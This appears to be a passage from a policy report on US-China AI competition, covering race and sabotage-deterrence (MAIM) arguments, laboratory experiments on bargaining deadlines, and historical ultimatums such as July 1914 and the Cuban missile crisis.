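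A lead in AI may not last long. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports an objection from two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, that the US and China are probably only months apart in AI. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, but an episode from January 2025 fits it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that R1's developers gave better algorithms as part of the explanation. The release shows that having fewer chips need not keep a country far behind, though one case can't establish how quickly rivals usually catch up.

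Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, think a lead of months could suddenly widen through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and so speed up their own improvement. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But they say that, on most projections, recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. A rival only a few months behind might start its own recursion before the leader finished. Whether the rival would still lose depends on how steeply progress accelerates, which nobody can yet measure.

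A state can act against a shift in power only if it sees the shift coming. Arnold cites a report that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. A surprise like that leaves no time for preventive action, but governments also learn from it that they could miss the next shift. A government that doesn't trust its own warning system has more reason to act early on weak evidence.

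The hardest question to judge is whether a lead would be decisive. A government has to turn a better model into weapons, cyber tools or economic strength, and in the meantime its rival still has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, for example through much better missile defences. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, suggest that a country that loses the initial race could pull ahead later if it is better at absorbing accidents and disruption. Both claims are forecasts. So far, the shift in power has looked more like the gradual one in the table, which bargainers can handle, than the sudden one. But governments act on what they expect, and some may expect a sudden shift.

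### Cutting corners to finish first

Expecting a decisive lead also affects how carefully each side builds the technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

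In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Greater enmity always makes disaster more likely. A lower maximum capability does too, because cutting corners then has more effect on who wins.

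Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. The table gives this risk for two teams in two versions of the model, calculated from its formulas.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the middle column, two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's each have an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance by half a point, but adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Neither team gains from the cut, so both stay safe. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks. If both capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead, while one with a large lead can be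 careful.

The right-hand column is an exception, because when enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest. The number of teams also affects the risk. Five teams at the settings in the middle column face a 60% risk of disaster even if they know nothing.

The information in the model is about who is ahead, so the model gives some reason not to publish rankings of national AI capability in the hope of calming anyone. It gives little reason to oppose inspections, because inspectors could instead check safety precautions, which the teams in the model can't promise each other to take.

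Newer work examines whether governments could agree not to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two earlier papers that treat AI as a trust dilemma because a race raises the risk of both war and losing control of the technology. If those papers are right, there is some hope in Fearon's remark that two states should find it easy to coordinate when coordination is their only problem.

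*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In a nuclear standoff, waiting is fairly safe because each side could still retaliate after an attack. Leaving aside the resources needed to prepare it, a first strike with a 10% chance of disarming the enemy makes sense in this model only if success is worth at least nine times the damage from failure. In the AI race, the state that waits cannot threaten a second strike. It gets almost nothing if the leader succeeds, and it suffers the full disaster if the leader loses control.

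### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival AI project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. They called the standoff created by this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

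The argument starts from a commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. Leading AI projects are also easy to damage, because they depend on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, chips from a fragile supply chain, and laboratories whose security is often lax. A threatened state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expects this, none should gain much by racing ahead. In the worked example, the threat is supposed to stop the 50% from falling to 20%, so that nobody has to rely on a promise about what happens afterwards.

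Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this standoff safer by explaining their escalation ladders in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing. It is hard to tell how much of this is prediction and how much is advice, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They think it is probably wrong as a prediction, because AI lacks the clear red lines and visibility that made nuclear deterrence work.

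Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines whether rivals could detect and interrupt dangerous progress in time, and argues that a recursion might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would probably take much longer, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines once they had more transparency.

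They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold, and nobody has tested it by taking down the US power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks because taking down a grid is a single hostile act against another country, whereas AI research proceeds gradually at home and much of it looks like ordinary business. A demand to stop research already under way is also closer to a compellent threat, which is harder to obey than a deterrent one.

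Arnold objects that states may misjudge each other's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they may miss a better algorithm, and they would have to follow many laboratories whose progress comes in bursts. The US might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and order sabotage. It might also miss a real sprint. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it. Worst of all, each side may expect the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but can't trust each other not to shoot first.

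Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame this risk on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal, which includes measures to improve visibility. That is partly fair, since governments would spy and worry even without the proposal. But a false alarm is more dangerous when a government has sabotage plans ready and has promised to use them.

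Hendrycks and Khoja's replies are least convincing on escalation. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that stops its programme under threat loses about as much as one that waits for the attack, so it has little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still slow the rival down and push it towards less risky methods. Protecting a project against sabotage would be expensive, and a rival that did so while refusing to negotiate would, in their view, confirm its "belligerent intentions". But a frightened government with no wish to dominate anyone would also protect its data centres after such a threat, and reading that protection as aggression is the mistake that drives Jervis's spiral.

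Efforts to protect AI projects from sabotage might succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if cyber and covert sabotage became very hard, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another nuclear power. The two countries' older disputes would add to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

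### Is it a race?

Much of this literature assumes that the US and China are in an AI race. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), for example, begins by saying that the race is likely to intensify. Critics think this assumption misdescribes what at least one of the two governments is doing.

The word "race" fits American rhetoric fairly well. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*, and the leading American laboratories say they want to build superintelligence or something close to it. Arnold observes that China's top laboratories instead talk about helping the country lead the world in AI by 2030. That kind of leadership could come from factories, exports and widespread use. The Chinese State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. A government with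 those aims competes with the US, but not necessarily for a prize that only the first to arrive can win.

American policy is also less unified than the word "race" suggests, since the Treasury and Commerce departments disagree over China. Still, Arnold finds that policy in both countries has tended to speed up AI development, with few limits on the most advanced models. Public plans also wouldn't reveal a secret project. "Race" probably describes the companies better than it does Chinese government policy.

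The claim that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world can do harm even if it is wrong. In the worked example, the declining state will accept a deal as long as it expects to have at least a 37.5% chance of winning later. If officials in Washington make this claim, they may persuade Beijing that its chance will fall below that level. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to this expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. If governments accepted that, they could treat a research programme as grounds for an attack.

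Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about where their technology is heading. If one breakthrough really would decide the competition between states, changing the vocabulary wouldn't remove the incentive to reach it first or to stop whoever was about to.

A government can also try to make coming second less disastrous. Frelinger and Mueller want the US to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. If resilience kept the declining state's later chance of winning at 40% instead of 20%, that state could count on 140 from the future, and its rival could keep the peace by conceding 90 of today's 100.

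## Experiments with people who bargain under time pressure

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker demonstrated the deadline effect in the laboratory in 1988. Pairs could make offers freely until a known deadline, and many settled in the last few seconds. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) reports that changing the bargaining conditions affected the terms of agreements much more than their timing.

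Agreements also cluster near deadlines outside the laboratory, though less tightly. The economists Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy studied 5,002 American labour negotiations and found that 31% of agreements fell on the deadline. Williams looked at a sample of civil lawsuits in Arizona in 1983 and found that 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, including 13% on the day of the trial.

These field figures can't show whether the deadlines helped, because without a trial date the same parties might have settled later, sooner, or not at all. Missing a deadline also isn't always disastrous, since a court will decide a case that doesn't settle, and workers whose contract has expired can often keep working under the old terms while their union negotiates. To measure a deadline's effect, an experiment has to change the deadline and keep everything else the same.

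### Ten minutes or ninety seconds

*Bargaining under Time Pressure* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2015) reports an experiment with 360 students at Bilkent University in Ankara. Each pair played two department heads who had to share a salary budget. Both first took a general knowledge quiz and learned which of them had done better. They then read that the company used to give the better performer 14,000 of 21,000 points. A die roll set the new budget at 15,000 or 27,000 points.

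Both sides in the story had a reasonable claim. The better performer on the quiz could cite the precedent and ask for two thirds, while the other could argue that the quiz had no effect on the size of the budget and ask for half. They could exchange any number of offers, each with a written message, but if they ran out of time, neither earned anything from the bargaining.

| Time allowed | Pairs | Pairs that failed to agree |
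|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89 | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 70 | 31.4% |
| 45 seconds | 21 | 38.1% |

The jump from 4.5% to 31.4% is far too large to be due to chance. The further rise at 45 seconds is based on only 21 pairs and could easily be noise.

Slow typing doesn't explain much of the effect of the short deadline. Pairs with 90 seconds exchanged about five offers on average, compared with eleven to twelve for pairs with ten minutes. Their opening positions were no more extreme either. In both groups, the better performers typically opened by asking for a little over two thirds and the others by proposing an equal split, so opening demands added up to 117% of the budget under the short deadline and 119% under the long one. Pairs who agreed settled on nearly the same terms, with the better performer getting 60% under the short deadline and 59% under the long one.

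Karagözoğlu and Kocher also report that concessions were about the same size in both groups, and they conclude that people with less time did not concede any faster. That doesn't quite follow. Pairs who reached a deal took 78 seconds on average under the short deadline and 395 under the long one, so they conceded about as much in a fifth of the time. Some pairs evidently can speed up when they have to. Those who can't are missing from the comparison, because it measures a concession as the difference between what someone first asked for and what they finally accepted, which leaves out every pair that failed to reach a deal.

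Time pressure seems to have raised the risk of failure most for pairs whose opening demands were far apart. In one version of Karagözoğlu and Kocher's statistical model, a pair with 90 seconds has about a 14% chance of failing to agree if their opening demands add up to exactly 100% of the budget, and about a 45% chance if they add up to 130%. With ten minutes, the chance is about 5% in both cases. These figures are rough because only four pairs failed with ten minutes, and the evidence that the gap between opening demands matters more under time pressure is statistically weak. But the pattern makes sense, because a pair can close a small gap in two or three offers, while a pair with a large gap needs time to find out that the other side means what it says.

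The short deadline also made equal splits less common. If negotiators in a hurry fall back on precedent, rushing would favour whoever benefits from the existing arrangement. This inference is weak here because the average shares barely changed.

### Why older experiments found more agreement

Psychologists had mostly been more optimistic about time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that high time pressure made negotiators concede and cooperate more, and reach agreement more often. In an earlier review, Daniel Druckman reached a similar conclusion and found that deadlines had a stronger effect on concessions than other kinds of time pressure.

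The experiments had mixed results. Karagözoğlu and Kocher list three, from 1976, 1986 and 2000, in which time pressure made agreement less common when both sides could make offers and counter-offers. But Harinck and De Dreu found in 2004 that people could get stuck early more often when they had plenty of time.

The results probably differ because the bargaining tasks differed. Time pressure can push people towards an obvious compromise when one exists. The Ankara students had two obvious settlements and each side preferred a different one, so hurrying would have pushed the two sides towards different settlements. Stuhlmacher and colleagues also found that time pressure had less effect when the opponent was inflexible and used tough tactics, and that it affected negotiators' strategy less in complex negotiations than in simple ones.

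Talks between Washington and Beijing about chips are complex, the negotiators are often inflexible, and each government has its own account of what would be fair. These experiments suggest that a tight deadline is unlikely to produce agreement under those conditions. A deadline looks more promising for something like the technical details of an incident channel, where the two sides want roughly the same thing and mainly have to get around to settling them.

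### Who gains from a deadline

A deadline can also change who gets the better deal. Gneezy and colleagues invented the reverse ultimatum game to isolate this effect. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer can either raise the offer by at least one token or walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

In theory, if both players care only about money, adding a deadline moves nearly the whole prize from the responder to the proposer. Without a deadline, the responder can keep refusing, because the proposer always does better by adding another token than by walking away with none. The responder should therefore end up with 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second, when the responder has no time to hold out for more, and offer a single token.

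Real people stayed much closer to the middle, but the deadline moved them in the predicted direction. Ninety-six people recruited in Boston, mostly students, each played 25 games, with a new random partner every time. The table below gives the average offer that responders accepted. The other columns, calculated from the number of games and agreements, include the games that ended without an agreement.

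| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accepted offer (tokens) | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.5 |
| Games without a deal | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Proposer's average over all games | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| Responder's average over all games | 11.7 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

In games that ended in a deal, the proposer earned nearly three tokens more under a one-minute deadline. When failed games are included, the proposer gained only about one token, and the responder lost more than three. Much of what the responder lost went to neither player. Some of the extra failures may have been accidents, since a player with only one minute could click too late. Still, a negotiator who judges a deadline by the agreements it produced will overestimate its benefit.

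The deadline also made people slower. Proposers with a three-minute limit made their final offer about a minute later, on average, than those with no deadline, and reached about three quarters of their agreements in the last 20 seconds. Without a deadline, 42% of agreements came within the first 40 seconds, so proposers didn't need the extra time to work out a deal. They were waiting until the responder could no longer ask for more. Governments that set a deadline to speed up negotiations may likewise see no serious offers until the final week.

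Gneezy and colleagues then added a second responder, whom the proposer could turn to after giving up on the first. With a three-minute deadline, the average accepted offer fell to about 8.5 tokens, and to about 7 in the last five games, as players gained experience. Only one game in 225 ended without a deal. Competition between responders therefore strengthened the proposer's position without the breakdowns that came with a deadline alone. However, the United States and China mostly have no such alternative to each other.

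### Hidden and uncertain deadlines

Participants in these experiments all saw the same clock. Real negotiators often know something about their own time limit that the other side doesn't, and many hide it because they think it makes them look weak.

Don Moore, who studies negotiation, found that people expect revealing their own deadline to hurt them, when it can help. If one side has to leave at five o'clock, the talks end at five for both. A negotiator who hides this deadline has to hurry while the other side takes its time. Revealing it gives the other side a reason to hurry too.

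The argument only works for a deadline that ends the talks for both sides. If an American president wants a deal before an election, Beijing can carry on negotiating after the vote and may get better terms by waiting. Delay then mainly hurts the president, so hiding the deadline may be sensible.

Sometimes nobody knows when the deadline will fall. *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* explains last-minute deals by each side's overconfidence about its bargaining power, and predicts that such deals disappear if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers quickly enough. In a later model by Calabuig and colleagues, however, bargainers sometimes stall even though the deadline could come at any moment.

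*Bargaining and Deadlines* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2025), an experiment registered in December 2025, could help decide between them. Buyers and sellers negotiate a price, and the talks end either after exactly 90 seconds or at a random moment up to 16 seconds later. The experimenters planned to compare how often people fail to agree and when they settle. Even a clear result should be applied to AI negotiations with caution, because uncertainty of a few seconds is very different from uncertainty about when, or whether, an AI breakthrough will come.

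### Refusing a final offer

The standard experiment on ultimatums is the ultimatum game, which has no time limit. Werner Güth and his colleagues first studied it in 1982. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people will give up money to refuse an offer they find unfair, and in practice proposers hand over much closer to half.

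People refuse offers more often when they are short of time. In a 2003 experiment by Sutter, Kocher and Strauss, described by Karagözoğlu and Kocher, people who were offered a share of a sum of money refused about 20% of offers when they had plenty of time and about 60% when they had very little. With time to think, they mainly refused offers of less than a fifth of the money. Under pressure, they often refused anything below half. That is a simple rule, and psychologists have found that people short of time fall back on simpler rules and give more weight to negative information.

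So a government that gives its rival 24 hours to answer may make refusal more likely, whatever it demands. But this effect may not carry over to governments, because the difference disappeared when participants played the game repeatedly, and foreign ministries have more practice at receiving demands than first-time players do. Haste is also only part of the explanation for refusals. *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015) found that participants still frequently refused cash offers after a 24-hour pause.

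The ultimatum game also leaves out the decision whether to carry out a threat. If the responder refuses, both players automatically get nothing, and the proposer cannot change that.

The reverse ultimatum game comes closer, because the proposer chooses whether to walk away. In theory the threat to do so isn't credible, since giving up one more token is always better than losing everything. But in the version with no deadline, proposers walked away in 38 of 300 games. They never did so when responders refused offers of 11 tokens or less. When responders refused 13 of the 25 tokens, proposers walked away about one time in five, although they could have offered 14 and kept 11.

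People do carry out threats that cost them money, which is a warning to anyone who relies on a rival's self-interest. They are most likely to do so after the other side refuses an offer they made and think is fair. Deliberate walkouts were rarer with a one-minute deadline, but many more games ran out of time. An annoyed proposer could let the clock run out, so we can't tell from the records which timeouts were due to anger and which to delay.

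### From students to governments

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the participants were mostly students playing for small sums. Each game in Boston was worth $1.25, and participants in Ankara earned about 40 lira on average, enough for a week of lunches at the student cafeteria.

Larger stakes may make people less willing to give up money to reject an unfair offer. Oechssler and colleagues found that participants refused unfair offers less often when they were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes instead of cash. But when leaders refuse a deal, the money they give up isn't only their own, and looking tough can benefit them at home. So it isn't clear that a minister negotiating over billions is more likely than a student bargaining over a dollar to accept any deal that beats having none.

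Experience also affects some of the results. The extra refusals under time pressure went away with practice. Karagözoğlu and Kocher suspect that their effect might be strongest among beginners, but they can't test this with their data because each pair bargained only once. The Boston proposers still benefited from a deadline after 25 games. Experienced diplomats may therefore be less likely to reject an offer out of haste but just as likely to wait until the last night.

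Dividing a single sum of money is a more serious limitation, because it hides one likely harm of rushing. The Ankara students couldn't make a wasteful agreement, since the software blocked any proposal that left points undivided. Governments can easily make one, for example by splitting every issue evenly. Henderson, Trope and Carnevale (2006), in *Negotiation From a Near and Distant Time Perspective*, found that people preferred to handle issues one at a time when a negotiation was close, and were more interested in handling them together when it was further off. They studied how far away the talks were, not how long they lasted, so this is indirect evidence. It suggests that a short deadline could worsen the deals that get made, as well as preventing others.

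Unlike envoys, most of the participants were also accountable to nobody, and the little evidence on how accountability matters is not encouraging. Mosterd and Rutte's 2000 experiment, which found fewer agreements under time pressure, was mainly about negotiators who were accountable to a constituency.

The biggest difference is that a laboratory deadline is final. The experimenter sets it, neither side can move it, and once it passes the money is gone. Among the deadlines governments face, it is most like one set by events, such as an AI breakthrough, and unlike the end of the US–China trade truce, which the two governments can postpone. A 31% failure rate among students with 90 seconds is therefore almost no guide to the odds on 10 January. It is a slightly better guide to what might happen if both governments became convinced that time was really running out while they were still far apart.

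These results are not evidence that failed talks lead to hostile moves, because the participants had no way to retaliate. When talks broke down in the Ankara experiment, the two students collected whatever else they had earned and went home without learning each other's names. In Boston, a responder whose partner walked away played the next game with someone else. To test for escalation, experimenters would have to keep the same pairs together after talks failed and let each participant reduce the other's earnings by giving up some of their own.

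## Ultimatums and time limits in past crises

Real crises should show whether ultimatums lead to escalation, because governments, unlike students in laboratory experiments, can retaliate when talks fail. Counts of past crises give no clear sign that ultimatums make war more likely, but the counts are hard to interpret because leaders chose when to issue ultimatums.

### How often military threats work

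In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Todd Sechser (2011) collected 210 episodes in which one state made a demand of another and threatened force if it refused. He counted only explicit demands for a material change, which ruled out China's 1950 warning to the US not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed the border. He also left out threats between states already at war, but kept probable bluffs and pretexts, because the target often couldn't have recognised them at the time.

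The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41%. Other researchers get different rates because they count different things, and none of these rates gives the odds that a future threat will succeed. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35%. Sweijs, in *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, studied only threats with a deadline and found compliance in almost half of the 87 made between 1920 and 2020. Art and Cronin, cited by the political scientist Matthew Cebul, examined 15 prominent American attempts at coercion and found no complete success.

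The differences within Sechser's data are more interesting.

| Circumstances of the threat | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Challenger outspends the target on its military | 59 of 163 (36%) |
| Challenger does not | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| Challenger has no such advantage | 81 of 177 (46%) |
| Challenger mobilises troops or holds manoeuvres | 81 of 162 (50%) |
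| Challenger does neither | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Challenger is a democracy | 26 of 65 (40%) |
| Challenger is not | 61 of 145 (42%) |

If audience costs made threats more believable, and democratic leaders faced higher ones, democracies should have done better than they did. The result fits Snyder and Borghard's doubts about how much those costs matter in practice.

The poor record of strong states is more surprising. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) offers an explanation based on what a target expects to happen after it gives in. Suppose a target would lose 20 by handing over a province and 30 by fighting. If the dispute ended there, it should hand over the province. But a strong challenger can make another demand, and a state that has given in once looks likely to do so again. If the target expects to lose another 15 that way, it would lose 35 by giving in, so it fights. The challenger could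 still persuade it to give in by asking for less or by offering something worth more than 5 in return. Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much a target's reputation matters to it, so they don't offer enough.

A coercer's strength can also make its promises harder to believe. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. The more certain a target is that the coercer will punish it, the harder it is to convince it that compliance will prevent the punishment. A target that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply.

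These findings apply only loosely to US–China talks. In Sechser's data, one major power threatened another in 20 of the 242 pairings of challenger and target. He counted only threats of force, which excludes disputes like those over US–China tariff deadlines. He did not record which threats had a deadline, though he notes that few had an explicit one because leaders like to keep their options open.

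### Ultimatums and the outbreak of war

The historian Paul Gordon Lauren warned in 1972 that ultimatums make war more likely by raising tension and leaving less room to bargain. In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) tested this on 406 crises between 1918 and 2007, counting implicit as well as explicit threats of force. War broke out in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14%).

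After adjustment for other causes of war, such as the involvement of a major power, ultimatums still had no clear effect. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the study's figures, runs from a 78% reduction in the odds of war to a 30% increase, so ultimatums could still make war moderately more likely.

Fey and Kenkel explain the missing correlation between ultimatums and war with a model in which one state doesn't know how strong its rival is. If the rival settles, it must get the same terms whatever its strength, because a weak rival could otherwise copy a stronger one to get a better deal. However long the talks last, weaker rivals accept those terms and the strongest fight, just as they would after a take-it-or-leave-it offer. No other method can therefore get a government a better result than an ultimatum, though some may do equally well. If governments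 choose well, crises with and without ultimatums should end in war equally often.

Adding an ultimatum to talks that were going well could still do harm, and Fey and Kenkel don't claim otherwise. Their model also excludes surprise attacks and the commitment problem, so it is least useful where a government fears that a breakthrough in AI will soon leave it weaker.

### Peace talks with and without deadlines

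Agreements reached in a hurry may also not last. In *Time to Agree*, Pinfari (2010) compared 68 rounds of negotiation in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005, most of them between governments and rebel movements. He scored each round from 0 to 1 on factors such as time pressure, the breadth of any agreement and how long it lasted, then looked for combinations that regularly occurred together. This method, fuzzy-set analysis, suits small numbers of complicated cases but doesn't estimate how much a deadline changes the chance of success.

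Negotiators under heavy time pressure reached both broad and limited agreements, but durable agreements were consistently associated with little or no time pressure. This association was stronger in complex negotiations, such as those with many issues or several factions that had to consent.

Pinfari's case studies suggest why. On Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea where rebels had been fighting for independence, New Zealand mediators refused to set deadlines. This gave the rebel factions time to agree among themselves before the official talks, so fewer of them had reason to reject the result. By the same reasoning, a quick deal between Beijing and the US Treasury may not survive the Commerce Department's objections.

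Pinfari also compared the talks at Dayton in 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, with those at Camp David in 2000, where Israeli and Palestinian leaders failed to agree. The mediators applied extreme time pressure in the last days of both. He concludes that such pressure helps only to overcome a narrow remaining obstacle. That fits the laboratory finding that a short deadline does more damage when the two sides are far apart.

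However, his measure of artificial time pressure is very broad. It includes summits hosted by a third country, which made up 39 of the 68 rounds. Mediators openly used deadlines in only 15. A summit puts some pressure on negotiators because they eventually have to go home, but it is very different from an ultimatum. The study is better evidence against hurrying complicated talks in general than against any particular kind of deadline.

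### George on coercive diplomacy

The American political scientist Alexander George studied when a government can use threats to make an opponent stop or undo something without going to war. He called this coercive diplomacy and developed his account of it in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, first published in 1971 and revised with William Simons in 1994.

George argued that in a full ultimatum, the threatened punishment has to be both believable and severe enough to matter. Governments often use weaker forms. In a tacit ultimatum, they convey urgency without setting a date, or let the opponent infer the threat from military preparations. In the "try-and-see" approach, they make a demand, take one limited step and wait for the response before deciding on another. They can also raise the pressure in stages, which George called a gradual turning of the screw.

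George thought coercion was more likely to work if the coercing state cared more about the outcome than its opponent did. A modest demand helps because the opponent has less reason to resist it. The opponent also has to feel that time is short and fear what will happen if it refuses, and both sides need to know exactly what would settle the dispute. George emphasized combining the threat with an offer of something the opponent would gain by complying.

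The target of an ultimatum may think it is a bluff, or accept only part of the demand and leave the coercer to decide whether that is enough. It may also attack first, as Japan did in 1941 after the US cut off its oil and demanded that it withdraw from China. Japan's leaders preferred war to giving up their empire, and waiting weakened their position because their oil reserves were shrinking.

George drew these conditions from a handful of American cases, and some are hard to judge in advance. If a target gives in, for example, analysts can easily decide afterwards that it cared less than the side making the threat. His account is more useful for working out what to ask about a threat than for predicting whether it will work.

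### Three time limits compared

The crises of 1914, 1962 and 2025 show how differently a time limit can work.

| | Austria-Hungary to Serbia, July 1914 | US to the Soviet Union, October 1962 | US to Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long was the limit? | 48 hours | About a day | About two months |
| Could the target meet the demand? | Only by letting Austrian officials take part in an inquiry on its soil | Yes | Unclear, because American terms shifted |
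| Was there a private way out? | No | Yes, over missiles in Turkey | Partly, through Omani mediation |
| What happened at expiry? | Austria-Hungary broke off relations, then declared war | The Soviet Union had already agreed to withdraw its missiles | Israel attacked, and the US joined nine days later |

On 23 July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum, nearly four weeks after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Serbia had until 6 p.m. on 25 July to accept ten demands without reservation. It accepted many of them, at least in part, but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials join the criminal inquiry into the plot. The Austro-Hungarian envoy read the reply, broke off relations and left Belgrade on the 6:30 train. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

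Vienna wanted Serbia to refuse. Most Austro-Hungarian ministers had agreed on 7 July to make demands that Serbia would almost certainly reject, and Sechser uses the note as his example of an ultimatum meant to provide a pretext. Historians still argue about how much Serbia conceded. Kaiser Wilhelm II, Austria-Hungary's ally, thought the reply removed every reason for war, while Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), considers it a polite rejection on most points.

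The short limit was itself harmful because it left other governments almost no time to intervene. Vienna held the note back until the French president was leaving St Petersburg, so that French and Russian leaders couldn't discuss it face to face. It then refused a Russian request for more time. On 26 July, a day after the limit had passed, Britain proposed a conference of four powers. More time might not have saved Serbia from an attack, but it would have given the other powers a better chance of keeping the war small.

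In October 1962, the US imposed a naval blockade around Cuba in response to Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. On 27 October, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy told him that the US needed a commitment by the next day that the missiles would be removed, and would otherwise remove them itself. In both men's accounts, Kennedy insisted that this was not an ultimatum. In George's terms, it was a tacit ultimatum that followed several days of try-and-see with the blockade.

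The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could agree to remove his missiles without abandoning Cuba, because President Kennedy publicly offered not to invade the island. Robert Kennedy privately assured Moscow that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey within four to five months, provided that the Soviets kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on the radio the next day, and the missiles in Turkey were gone by the following April. The secrecy let President Kennedy make a concession that he thought he could not defend in public, but it also prevented Khrushchev from citing that concession to justify his retreat.

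The deadline and the private assurance may not have produced the deal. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, found that Khrushchev was arguing for withdrawal before he heard Dobrynin's report. The deadline may also have been less firm than it sounded. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed in 1987 that the president had prepared a way for the UN to propose a public exchange of the missiles if Khrushchev refused.

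How to classify the Cuban missile crisis is open to dispute. Sechser counts it as an American threat. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a reviewer of his later work used the crisis to show that calling one side the "challenger" can be arbitrary, because the Soviet Union had changed the situation first by sending the missiles.

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing talks on a new nuclear agreement. American officials told reporters that he had set a two-month limit. He also said publicly that there would be bombing if Iran did not make a deal. Talks began on 12 April with Oman as mediator, and the two sides had met five times by late May.

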